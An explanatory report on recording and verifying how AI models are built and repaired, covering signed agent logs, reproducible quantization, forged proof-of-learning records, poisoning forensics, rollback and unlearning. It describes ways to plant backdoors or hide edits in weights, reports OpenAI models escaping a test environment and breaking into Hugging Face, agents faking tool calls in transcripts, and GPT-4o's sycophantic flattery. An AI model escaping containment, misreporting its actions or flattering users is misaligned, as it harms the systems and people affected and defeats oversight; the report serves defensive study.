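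The proposed Agentic Process Evidence system starts with a log of each agent session, containing the prompts, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its result. When someone commits the change, a separate program signs an in-toto statement whose subject is the commit. The statement's predicate gives the digest and location of each session log, and can list the models, tools and guidelines involved, the person accountable for the change, and its reviewers. A gate then blocks the commit from being merged or deployed if the statement is missing or a log no longer matches its digest.

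The record has separate fields for the model the user requested and the model that answered, if known. An investigator might need this distinction because a provider can redirect requests to another model. But the general format makes both fields and the list of reviewers optional, so a firm that wants every commit to have a session, a model and a reviewer on record must write that rule into its gate. Even then, a reviewer's name in the record doesn't prove that the person read the change carefully.

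The agent must not be able to edit its own log, so Kainan and Hershman would keep the logs and the signing key out of reach of its tools. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. An independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A session that bypasses the log collector leaves no log, so the gate has to treat missing evidence as a failure.

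The format also covers customer support, where the subject is the conversation log or support case instead of a commit. The retailer could use it to connect a refund to the conversation and the model that approved it. Kainan and Hershman describe the components and give example records, but do not report running the system.

### What a digest can keep secret

Developers may object that detailed records would expose trade secrets, customers' conversations or copyrighted text. They can avoid much of this exposure by publishing a digest of each file and keeping the file itself private. If a court or an auditor later asks for the training data and the developer supplies a cleaner version, its digest won't match the published one. VAMP's ledger could store just the digest of a manifest, and Tan and colleagues would record some training settings and hardware details only as hashes.

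A Merkle tree also lets a developer disclose one item at a time. Given one training document and about 20 digests, an auditor can confirm that the document belongs to a collection of a million without seeing the others. To show that a document is absent, the developer can sort the tree by digest and reveal the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. This works only for exact copies, since adding one space to a poisoned document completely changes its digest.

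A plain digest does not hide information that an outsider can guess. Suppose it covers only a choice of optimizer, learning rate and batch size, with 10, 100 and 20 plausible values. An outsider can hash all 20,000 combinations in under a second and see which one matches. The standard remedy is to add a long random number r, called a salt, before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ x)

Without the salt r, guessing x is no longer feasible. The developer keeps r secret and reveals it only to the auditor. The salt also helps when a customer asks for a conversation to be deleted. If the retailer deletes r as well, nobody can use the digest that stays in the log to confirm a guess about what the customer said.

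Other information can still leak. The public log shows who signed something and when, so a competitor might learn that a firm is about to release a model. Firms can run a private version of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't monitor the log. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) mentions research on transparency logs that protect signers' privacy. Kainan and Hershman's statements also contain the logins or email addresses of owners and reviewers, which remain readable even if the firm deletes the session logs.

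The larger limitation is that a secret file is as useless to an outside investigator as an unrecorded one. The retailer cannot search its base model's training data for an odd phrase if it has only a digest. It needs the developer, or an auditor the developer trusts, to search the data and report honestly. If the developer has deleted the data, nobody can recover it from the digest.

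## Checking a record against the model itself

A training record can be false even if all its digests and signatures are valid. To catch this, someone has to compare the record with the model. They can repeat a recorded step and check that it produces the same file, a method called re-derivation. They can examine evidence the trainer collected during training, such as saved checkpoints or a mathematical proof. Or they can rely on a processor that reports which program it ran.

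### Reproducible builds

Programmers first faced this problem in ordinary software. Anyone can read the source code of free software, but most people download a compiled version, and a compromised build server could add malicious code while compiling it. Reproducible Builds (2026) is a project to make a given source produce identical files every time it is compiled. Independent parties can then compile the program and compare digests to check whether any build was compromised.

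Compiling the same source twice may not give the same bytes. The output may contain the time of the build or the name of a folder, or it may list files in whatever order the disk returned them. Programmers remove most of this variation by standardising these details. For the rest, they record the build environment, meaning the compiler, its settings and the type of processor, so that others can recreate it. Liu and Tsai report that continuous tests reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Reproducible Builds described a server in February 2026 that tries to rebuild the packages Debian officially distributes, and announced in May that Debian would ship reproducible packages from its next release onward.

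### Why the same step gives different weights

For models, the variation is in the weights, so nobody can simply strip it out. Computers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 equals 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) equals 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

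Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why the order of operations changes. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each large calculation among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. Delays in fetching data from memory also affect which thread goes first. Software settings can force a fixed order on one type of GPU but not across types. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences grow.

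Quantization is a much shorter calculation and usually runs on an ordinary processor, but it has a similar problem. The program divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, to be multiplied by a scale that the block shares. It tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. Much of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Some processors round after each operation, while others can combine the two operations and round once, which is called floating-point contraction. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 with two roundings and 0.0088 with one. If two scales give almost the same error, such a difference can change which one the program keeps, and therefore the numbers it stores.

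Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, using the same release of llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the GGUF format. Each machine produced identical files whenever it repeated a conversion, but the two machines' files differed for three of the four formats tested. When the researchers switched off floating-point contraction, the files matched in all four formats. Quality barely changed, with perplexity going from 10.744 to 10.750. In September 2026, llama.cpp still enabled contraction by default wherever the compiler and processor allowed it.

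### Signed weights and the file people run

A developer typically signs the full-precision weights it releases, but many people run a version quantized by a volunteer. The volunteer's signature does not link that version to the developer's weights, so someone has to repeat the quantization to check that the volunteer did it honestly.

Liu and Tsai examined how often the published information makes this possible. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which turned out to contain no suitable file. For the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could obtain

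- the source weights;
- the name and version of the quantization program;
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one;
- the build environment.

The calibration file, or importance matrix, records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, so the program can round those more carefully.

None of the 198 repositories passed. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The researchers therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write, and found 19 that gave the llama.cpp release but none that gave the compiler, the target processor or the contraction setting. The source weights and any calibration file were available for 148 repositories, or for 111 if the source weights had to be in the repository itself.

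The score of 0 out of 198 measures missing records and does not mean that the files are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only what the model cards said, they succeeded with one. They then supplied two settings that the cards omit. One was the contraction setting. The other was the publisher's choice of precision for each table of weights, which they could read from the finished file. With both, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on an x86 processor, the kind Intel and AMD make, and five on an ARM processor, the kind in Apple's recent computers. (The x86 build already had contraction off by default, so there the choice of precisions made the difference.)

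Two files failed only on ARM because the processors stored some blocks of zeros with different bytes, although the values were equal. The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp whose build is tailored to the exact processor it is compiled on, and the file matched none of the six configurations the researchers tried.

The calibration file was another obstacle because the researchers could not reproduce any of its 186 sets of values exactly, even when they ran the same text through the same model. The values typically differed by about 5 parts in 100,000, yet quantizing with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and include its digest in the record.

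Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, so that ordinary users would not have to repeat it themselves. The retailer could start signing such lists immediately for files it converts itself, which would add a few lines to its record.

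### Honest differences as a hiding place

A more lenient checker might accept a file that nearly matches the rebuilt one. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, honest rebuilds with and without contraction differed in 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. An attacker can hide changes among these differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that a checker who does not know the build environment could overlook about 2 million small edits spread evenly through the model.

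A targeted edit can be more dangerous even though it changes far less. The researchers altered the numbers that represent a single token, keeping every change below the size their statistical test is meant to detect. When asked to complete "the opposite of hot is", the edited model answered "hot". The same method changed a factual answer but failed on a simple sum. Any of these edits would have changed the model's digest, so an exact comparison would have detected them.

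### How many blocks to check

To save work, a checker could re-derive a random sample of the file's blocks instead of the whole file. Suppose that m of its N blocks have been altered and the checker examines k of them at random. The chance of missing every altered block is at most

(1 − m/N)^k ≤ e^(−km/N)

For a 95% chance of detection, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, so

k = (N/m) × ln 20 ≈ 3N/m

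If an attacker alters 100 blocks in a million, checking about 30,000 random blocks, or 3% of the file, is enough. If the attacker alters only one block, the checker has to examine 95% of the file.

A quantized model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks, so detecting a change to 100 of them would take roughly 810,000 checks. Liu and Tsai point out that each check also needs the matching part of the source weights. If the developer signed a single digest of the whole source file, the checker has to download all 14 gigabytes to verify any part, and it is then simpler to repeat the entire conversion.

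### What a perfect match can miss

Even an exact match shows only that the recorded inputs produce the published file. If the source weights were malicious, converting them exactly as recorded still produces a harmful file. Liu and Tsai cite an attack called Mind the Gap, which uses full-precision weights prepared to behave well until somebody quantizes them. They tried its public code on a small model and did not get a working attack, so it may be harder to carry out than the original work suggests. If the attack does work, everyone who rebuilds the file will get the same harmful result and report a match.

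The same is true of other inputs the publisher chooses, such as the calibration file. In training, these inputs include the random numbers, which a dishonest trainer can pick to plant an undetectable backdoor.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Repeating a quantization takes a computer minutes or hours, whereas repeating the training of a large base model could cost millions of dollars. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, suggested repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data it used in between. A verifier loads the checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps to get W′_(t+k), and compares this with the trainer's own checkpoint. Because of numerical noise, the verifier accepts anything close enough:

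distance(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k)) < δ

To save time, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged history would contain suspiciously large ones. The researchers argued that forging a history would take at least as much computing as training the model.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to forge a training record with less computation. A thief who has only the final weights of a stolen model can draw a straight line to them from some starting weights and log points along it as checkpoints. If neighbouring points are closer together than the verifier's tolerance, δ, the thief needs only training data that barely changes the weights. The verifier repeats the step, ends up close to the next checkpoint and accepts it. A developer could use the same method to give a backdoored model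 a training record that shows no tampering.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one of these attacks to work and found that the other depended on a setting the verifier controls. Their own attacks needed less computation and worked under a range of settings. Because the verifier checks the largest changes, an attacker can also include a few large steps of genuine training for it to check. The researchers, who include most of the original team, trace the weakness to the tolerance δ, which nobody can set safely because the noise in honest training is too hard to predict.

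### Removing the noise

If honest trainers always get identical weights, the verifier needs no tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer and verifier both calculate at higher precision than the model needs and regularly round the results, which removes most of the noise. When a value lies almost exactly between two rounded values, they may round it in opposite directions, so the trainer records which direction it used. With this method, they got identical models when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

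In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), special software makes every GPU add numbers in the same order instead. The client gives the same job to at least two companies. If they return different weights, a referee with little computing power can find out which one is wrong:

1. Each company sends digests of, say, 20 checkpoints.
2. The referee finds the first pair of digests that differ.
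3. The companies repeat only the training before that point, back to the last match, saving checkpoints more often.
4. They continue until they reach a single training step, and then a single operation within it.
5. The referee performs that operation itself.

With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the companies repeat just over 5% of the training (1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + …). The client gets the right answer if at least one company is honest. The client pays for the job at least twice. Fixing the order of addition also made training and running a Llama model with 1 billion weights about 60% slower.

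*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software meant to check training while it happens, with far less overhead. After every update to the weights, the software adds an entry to a signed chain, with digests of the training data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. It also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the recorded data and training program produce the recorded result. For a language model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. In tests on models with at least 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma report almost certain detection whenever the trainer secretly added or swapped enough data for a meaningful poisoning attack.

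Those simulated attacks spread their changes evenly through the training. If the software checks 1% of updates, the chance that it misses n dishonest ones is

0.99ⁿ

If a trainer checks a random 1% of updates, the chance of missing every altered update is about 5% when 300 were altered but 90% when 10 were. All 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues could fit into a few large updates. It is unclear whether such a concentrated attack would leave a lasting backdoor, but a trainer worried about this kind of attack could check more than 1% of updates.

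The system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer cannot extract its keys or imitate it, but a determined trainer with full control of the machine has plenty of time to try. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof, but the low overheads come from the version with the scrambled program.

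### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or data. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the weights and data, which works like a digest and prevents the trainer from changing them later.

Most of the calculation in training is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. The sumcheck protocol checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer has to answer consistently. Each round halves the number of terms still in question. A trainer can cheat successfully only by being lucky with one of the random numbers, which practically never happens because the verifier draws them from an enormous range. For functions that are awkward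 to express as sums, the trainer proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

The proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is much harder to prove than answering a single prompt, because it takes many steps, each depending on the last, and often involves randomness. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early work covered simple models, though one system could prove an update to a network with 10 million weights in under a second.

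Recent systems can handle larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the base model unchanged. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports taking between 122 and 249 seconds to prove one training step on a single example, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that the proving takes about a thousand times as long as the training step. If the retailer fine-tuned on 3,000 conversations one at a time, proving a single pass through them would take four to nine days, not counting the commitments.

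*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, and ties each one to a record of where the data came from. Proving 10,000 steps would still take about two to four days, but a laptop can check the final proof for a whole run in under a fifth of a second.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's test result to avoid the computation needed to prove its training. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof shows how well a hidden model performs but not how it was made. As with any other test, an auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger would miss the backdoor.

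A proof about the training data may be more useful to an investigator. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes audits in which the developer computes a requested function of its private data and proves that the answer is correct. The retailer could ask whether an odd phrase occurs in its base model's training text without seeing the text or having to trust the developer's answer. The developer would still need to have kept the data and proved that it used that data to train the model.

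### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the processor computes a digest of the loaded software. In remote attestation, the processor signs this digest with a key that only the chip holds and that the manufacturer has certified. A customer elsewhere can check the signature and compare the digest with that of the program they expected. A compromised operating system could misreport which program is running, but it cannot forge the chip's signature.

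*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this to a whole machine-learning pipeline. Each step runs in a protected environment, alongside a small program that computes digests of the step's inputs and outputs. When the step ends, the program signs a statement containing these digests and the processor's report. The statement also includes the digests of the statements for the step's inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from a finished model back to its data. A transparency log stores the statements.

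The researchers, who work at Intel, tested Atlas with Intel's own protected environments in two case studies, fine-tuning BERT, an older language model for analysing text, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, though they call these measurements preliminary. The main gap is in GPU support. Atlas protects data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but at the time few GPUs and other accelerators could attest to what they were running. Nearly all training of large models runs on such chips.

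Atlas assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware. In 2025 several academic teams showed that this assumption can be risky for Intel and AMD server processors. Someone with access to a server could attach a cheap device to its memory and observe or interfere with the encrypted data passing to and from the processor. In some of these attacks, the researchers recovered the key that signs attestations, which would let an attacker issue convincing reports about programs that never ran. Srivastava and colleagues had warned in 2024 that customers could lose all their security guarantees if someone extracted the key from even one GPU.

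The danger of a hardware attack depends on who has access to the machine. A retailer that rents servers from a large cloud company may trust the company's guards and locks. But if a model's developer owns the servers, the developer, whose honesty is in question, also has the best opportunity to attack the hardware.

### Assumptions, costs and coverage

| Method | What the checker must trust | Cost | Largest model tested | Are weights and data kept private? |
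|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-deriving a quantized file (Liu and Tsai) | One honest rebuilder | Repeating the conversion | 7 billion weights | No |
| Training twice with a referee (Arun and colleagues) | One honest company | More than double | 1 billion | Not from the companies |
| Random replay (Liu and Sharma) | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion | Mostly |
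| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | Standard cryptographic assumptions | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion, for one step | Yes |
| Remote attestation (Spoczynski and colleagues) | The chip, its maker and whoever guards it | Up to 8% more time | About 2 billion | Yes |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and hardware and checked different steps. Still, it is fairly clear that the low-overhead methods for checking training require trust in a machine that the trainer may control, while the method that requires the least trust is too slow for more than modest fine-tuning. None of the experiments used a model close in size to the largest current ones.

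The retailer can check the conversion step most easily, because it already has the source weights and can ask a second engineer to repeat the conversion on another machine. It could also repeat its own fine-tuning if it records the random seed and software versions and uses the same type of GPU. It can do little to check the base model unless the developer cooperates.

None of the methods in the table would detect the contractor's odd phrase, because Dataset 1 did produce Model 1. If the record passed a check, that would still help the security team trace the backdoor. It would rule out secret training on another dataset, so the team could concentrate on Dataset 1 and the people who labelled it.

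## From a discovered flaw to a repaired model

Premise 3 is that finding, tracing and removing a vulnerability depend on a record of changes. To see how far this is true, suppose a customer has reported the odd phrase to the retailer and an engineer has confirmed that it works. The security team now has to find the cause and everything else it affected, deploy a good version and confirm that the repair worked.

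### Searching the history by halving

Say the retailer has made 1,000 changes to its chatbot since launch and recorded them in order. Version 0 ignored the odd phrase and version 1,000 responds to it. Testing the versions one by one could take 999 tests. It is much faster to start with version 500. If that version responds to the phrase, the culprit is among the first 500 changes, and if not, it is among the last 500. Each test halves the number of suspects, so a history of n changes needs about

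log₂ n

tests. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten tests are enough for 1,000 changes. Programmers call this method bisection, and Git has a command for it. If the culprit is change 700, the search goes as follows:

| Test | Version tried | Responds to the phrase? | Changes still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | No | 500 |
| 2 | 750 | Yes | 250 |
| 3 | 625 | No | 125 |
| 4 | 687 | No | 63 |
| 5 | 718 | Yes | 31 |
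| 6 | 702 | Yes | 15 |
| 7 | 694 | No | 8 |
| 8 | 698 | No | 4 |
| 9 | 700 | Yes | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | No | 1 |

A very detailed record hardly slows the search. If the retailer recorded ten times as many changes, it would need only three or four more tests. The team also doesn't have to record what any change was for, as long as it can recreate each version.

### When halving gives the wrong answer

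Halving assumes that a single change turned a good version into a bad one. If two changes are harmless separately but harmful together, the search finds whichever came later and misses the other. If either change is harmful by itself, the search finds the earlier one, and the flaw remains after the team reverses that change. This would happen if the contractor had planted the odd phrase in two batches of examples.

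In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The flaw seems to have had several causes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

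The team also needs the intermediate versions. If the retailer kept only every 50th version, about five tests would narrow the search to 50 changes. The team would then have to rebuild the missing versions or read through the 50 entries and guess.

Finally, halving needs a test that separates good versions from bad ones. The retailer's team has one because the customer supplied the phrase. If the team knew only that some customers were getting refunds they shouldn't, it might test each version with ordinary conversations, which almost never contain the trigger. Every version would then pass, and after ten passes the search would end at change 1,000, the most recent one. So when a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the search can identify the wrong change even if the record of changes is perfect.

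A flaw that appears only some of the time causes a milder form of the same problem. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, and later tests cannot correct it. Checking a single version for a flaw that affects 1 in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 test conversations. To keep the risk of a miss below 5% across a search of ten tests, the team would need about 5,300 conversations per test.

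### What each test costs

Testing an old prompt takes seconds, but testing an old dataset may mean training a model on it. The retailer fine-tunes on a few thousand examples, so ten training runs might take it a few days. For the developer of a large base model, ten runs could be too expensive. Lohn and Hoffman gave $4.6 million as the estimated cost of retraining GPT-3, so ten runs would cost $46 million.

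The runs would also have to happen one after another, because each result determines which version to test next. If each run took a month, the search would take ten. The developer could speed it up by training nine versions at once, which divides the history into ten parts instead of two. Three rounds would then be enough to search 1,000 changes, but the 27 runs would cost about $124 million.

Saved checkpoints can let the search use much less computation, because a developer who kept them throughout a long training run can test them for the flaw without any retraining. This works best if the model learned the flaw from data it processed within a short period. If the poisoned documents were spread through the training data, the flaw might develop gradually, and the checkpoints would show only roughly when it became noticeable.

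### Tracing misbehaviour to training examples

The search may end at a change such as "added Dataset 1", and that dataset may contain several thousand examples. Continuing the search by halving the dataset often fails, because poisoned examples work as a group. If the contractor planted 500 of them and 250 would have been enough, a model trained on either half of the dataset could still have the backdoor.

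Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that searches for the whole group. It starts from one successful attack, consisting of an input xₐ and the model's wrong answer yₐ, and removes innocent examples in stages:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's weights would change if the model forgot that example.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
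3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster by training it to give every possible answer equal probability on those examples, while keeping its answers to the others.
4. If the attack works at least as well on the copy, mark the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until they cannot be divided further.

The test in step 4 is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

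where F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy, and ℓ is lower the more confident a model is in the wrong answer.

In tests on six kinds of poisoning attack against image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. It took between 2 minutes, for 762 photographs of faces, and about three and a half hours, for 2.6 million. Influence functions, an older way to estimate the effect of individual examples, scored below 69% on both measures on a small image dataset and had not finished after 15 days on a large one.

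When the attacker could also change the labels, 10% of the training data was poisoned by default, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that *Poison Forensics* does poorly on code-completion models when the poison is scarcer and better disguised. They hid 20 poisoned examples (140 for one type of attack) among 80,000 clean files, and *Poison Forensics* missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack. Gao and colleagues attribute such failures to malicious code written to look harmless.

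Their own method, CodeTracer, missed between 0% and 3%. It starts with a bad completion that a user has reported. A language model describes the unsafe logic in it, and a search program retrieves the 500 training examples with the most similar code. The language model then checks whether each example does the same unsafe thing. Tracing one completion took under a minute and cost 33 cents. The method also worked with 8 million clean examples, and it worked when the attacker added comments to mislead the language model.

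In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files as poisoned. That is an error rate of only 0.05%, but because just 20 files were poisoned, about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Losing 40 good files hardly matters to a team that wants to clean a dataset, but these errors matter much more if the team plans to accuse whoever supplied the flagged files.

CodeTracer also relies on the poisoned examples resembling the bad output. It would probably work in the retailer's case, since the contractor's examples presumably show the chatbot approving refunds. It would be unlikely to find the number sequences that passed on a liking for owls, or the insecure code that led a model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

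Neither method needs a log of every training step, but both need the training data. CodeTracer also needs the reported prompt and completion, while Shan and colleagues' method needs the exact attack input, the model and the training pipeline. Other methods require more. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying which participants attacked a model that many of them train together, each on private data. According to Gao and colleagues, methods of this kind typically assume that somebody stored gradient information during training.

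Even a perfect list of poisoned examples does not identify the attacker. Shan and colleagues say that investigators must combine it with logs of where the data came from. For instance, an attacker may have broken into a server and added the examples after the developer screened the data. The logs would then help the developer decide whether to drop a supplier or secure the server.

An attacker could also fabricate a complaint to get an innocent supplier blamed. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly and suggest that a person review the reports. If the retailer keeps its own copy of each conversation, the reviewer can check whether the reported one took place.

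### Finding everything affected

Once the team knows that Dataset 1 is the cause, it can run a forward query on the lineage graph to list the models made from that dataset. These models do not fall within a simple range of version numbers. The team also has to find the affected customers. If the record shows when the first model trained on Dataset 1 went into service, the team can limit its review to refunds approved after that date.

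After a break-in, a company may have to show that the intruder changed nothing. Hugging Face faced this task in July 2026, after OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability broke into its systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the whole attack to 9–13 July. The models gained write access to some of the company's source code repositories. Altered code there could have ended up in software that many other firms install.

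Hugging Face made its first public statement on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. It was more cautious about the models, datasets and applications on its public hub, saying it had found "no evidence of tampering". It was still assessing whether the intruder had accessed customers' data.

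Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the timeline confirmed that the intruder had write access. The company's review found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to automated workflows, and the published images and packages matched their expected digests. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected to the test the models were taking.

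The strength of a finding like this depends on the records behind it. A matching digest is good evidence only if the company computed the expected digest from a clean file before the break-in and kept it where the intruder could not replace it. A clean commit history can be trusted only if the intruder could not have rewritten it or engineers had other copies to compare it with.

The review also depended on how much of the intruder's activity the company could see. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". The company pieced these together from its own logs and from logs it retrieved from a server the intruder had used. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the results "bounded findings". For example, the company found no changes to an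 internal database made from the machines it examined, but this does not rule out changes made from other machines. As noze points out, the timeline is the victim's own account, and no outside investigator had confirmed it at the time.

The logs were also hard to interpret. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets the intruder had taken, because much of the recorded traffic was encoded. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs and said that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's, but their safety restrictions blocked much of the work, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

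The incident supports premise 3 in one respect. Inspecting a package might reveal malicious code, but comparing it with a trusted digest can show that it is unchanged. Users can make the same comparison for most files on the hub if they saved a digest before July.

### Going back to an earlier version

A company can remove a flaw it does not yet understand if it has kept a version without that flaw. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Sunday had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. When it published its explanation on 2 May, it was still working out the cause.

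The rollback counts against a strict reading of premise 3, because OpenAI removed the flaw without first tracing it to a particular change. But OpenAI still needed the old version and had to know which version to restore.

This rollback was easier than many others would be because the flaw was only days old and obvious to users, so the previous version clearly did not have it. A backdoor could have been in use for a year before anyone noticed it. The retailer would then have to search its history for the last clean version, and restoring that version would undo a year of improvements, perhaps including security fixes.

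OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it could replace the model for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies that firms have downloaded. A firm that restores an old model also needs the matching prompt, template, settings and serving software.

### Retraining and unlearning

If no acceptable earlier version exists, the team can remove the poisoned examples and train again, sometimes without starting from the beginning. If a log shows that the first poisoned example came 80% of the way through training, the developer can resume from a checkpoint saved just before that point and repeat only the last fifth. The retailer can fine-tune its base model again without the contractor's examples. It then has to remake the merged model, and before training a new Model 2, it should discard the chat logs that Model 1 wrote.

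Retraining fails if enough poison remains in the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that poisoned examples that were missed can restore the backdoor in the new model. If an attacker planted 10,000 documents and a forensic method found 97% of them, 300 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

However, the examples that a method misses may be the less harmful ones. In one attack on a face-recognition model, Shan and colleagues removed only the poisoned photographs that their method had missed, and retrained the model. The attack's success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random. When Gao and colleagues removed the examples that CodeTracer had traced, the attacks succeeded on at most 3% of the prompts they targeted.

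Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining. It adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. If D is the full dataset and S is the part to forget, the ideal is

Unlearn(Train(D), S) ≈ Train(D without S)

*Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that unlearning became important because privacy laws give people the right to have their data deleted. A developer handling a deletion request knows exactly what S is, but after a poisoning attack the developer may have found only part of it.

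In 2024, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues found that unlearning often failed to remove the effects of poisoning (*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*). Schoepf and Foster designed their method for cases where the developer has identified only some of the poison. It removed poison more effectively than the earlier method it was based on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, the title of a 2025 paper, *Ascent Fails to Forget*, suggests that even ordinary data is still difficult to forget. The "ascent" is gradient ascent, a common approach to unlearning that adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the unwanted examples.

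Retraining is probably better for a firm like the retailer, because its fine-tuning is cheap and it can discard any data it suspects. Unlearning is more attractive to the developer of a large base model, for whom retraining might cost millions of dollars. Such a developer could also continue training on clean data, which slowly weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The developer would not need a list of poisoned examples, but would need to know the trigger to tell when the backdoor was gone.

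### Confirming the repair

A rollback is the easiest repair to check. The team computes the digests of the restored files, compares them with those recorded when that version was in service, and tries the odd phrase again. If the digests match and the serving software is the same, the chatbot should behave as it did then.

Retraining and unlearning produce new weights, so the team has no earlier digest to compare them with and has to judge the new model by its behaviour. The team should test variations of the phrase as well as the original, because a repair might block the exact wording but leave the backdoor open to a slightly different one. It can also compare how often the repaired chatbot and the base model approve the same requests. If the base model is clean and the repaired chatbot approves noticeably more of them, part of the backdoor may remain.

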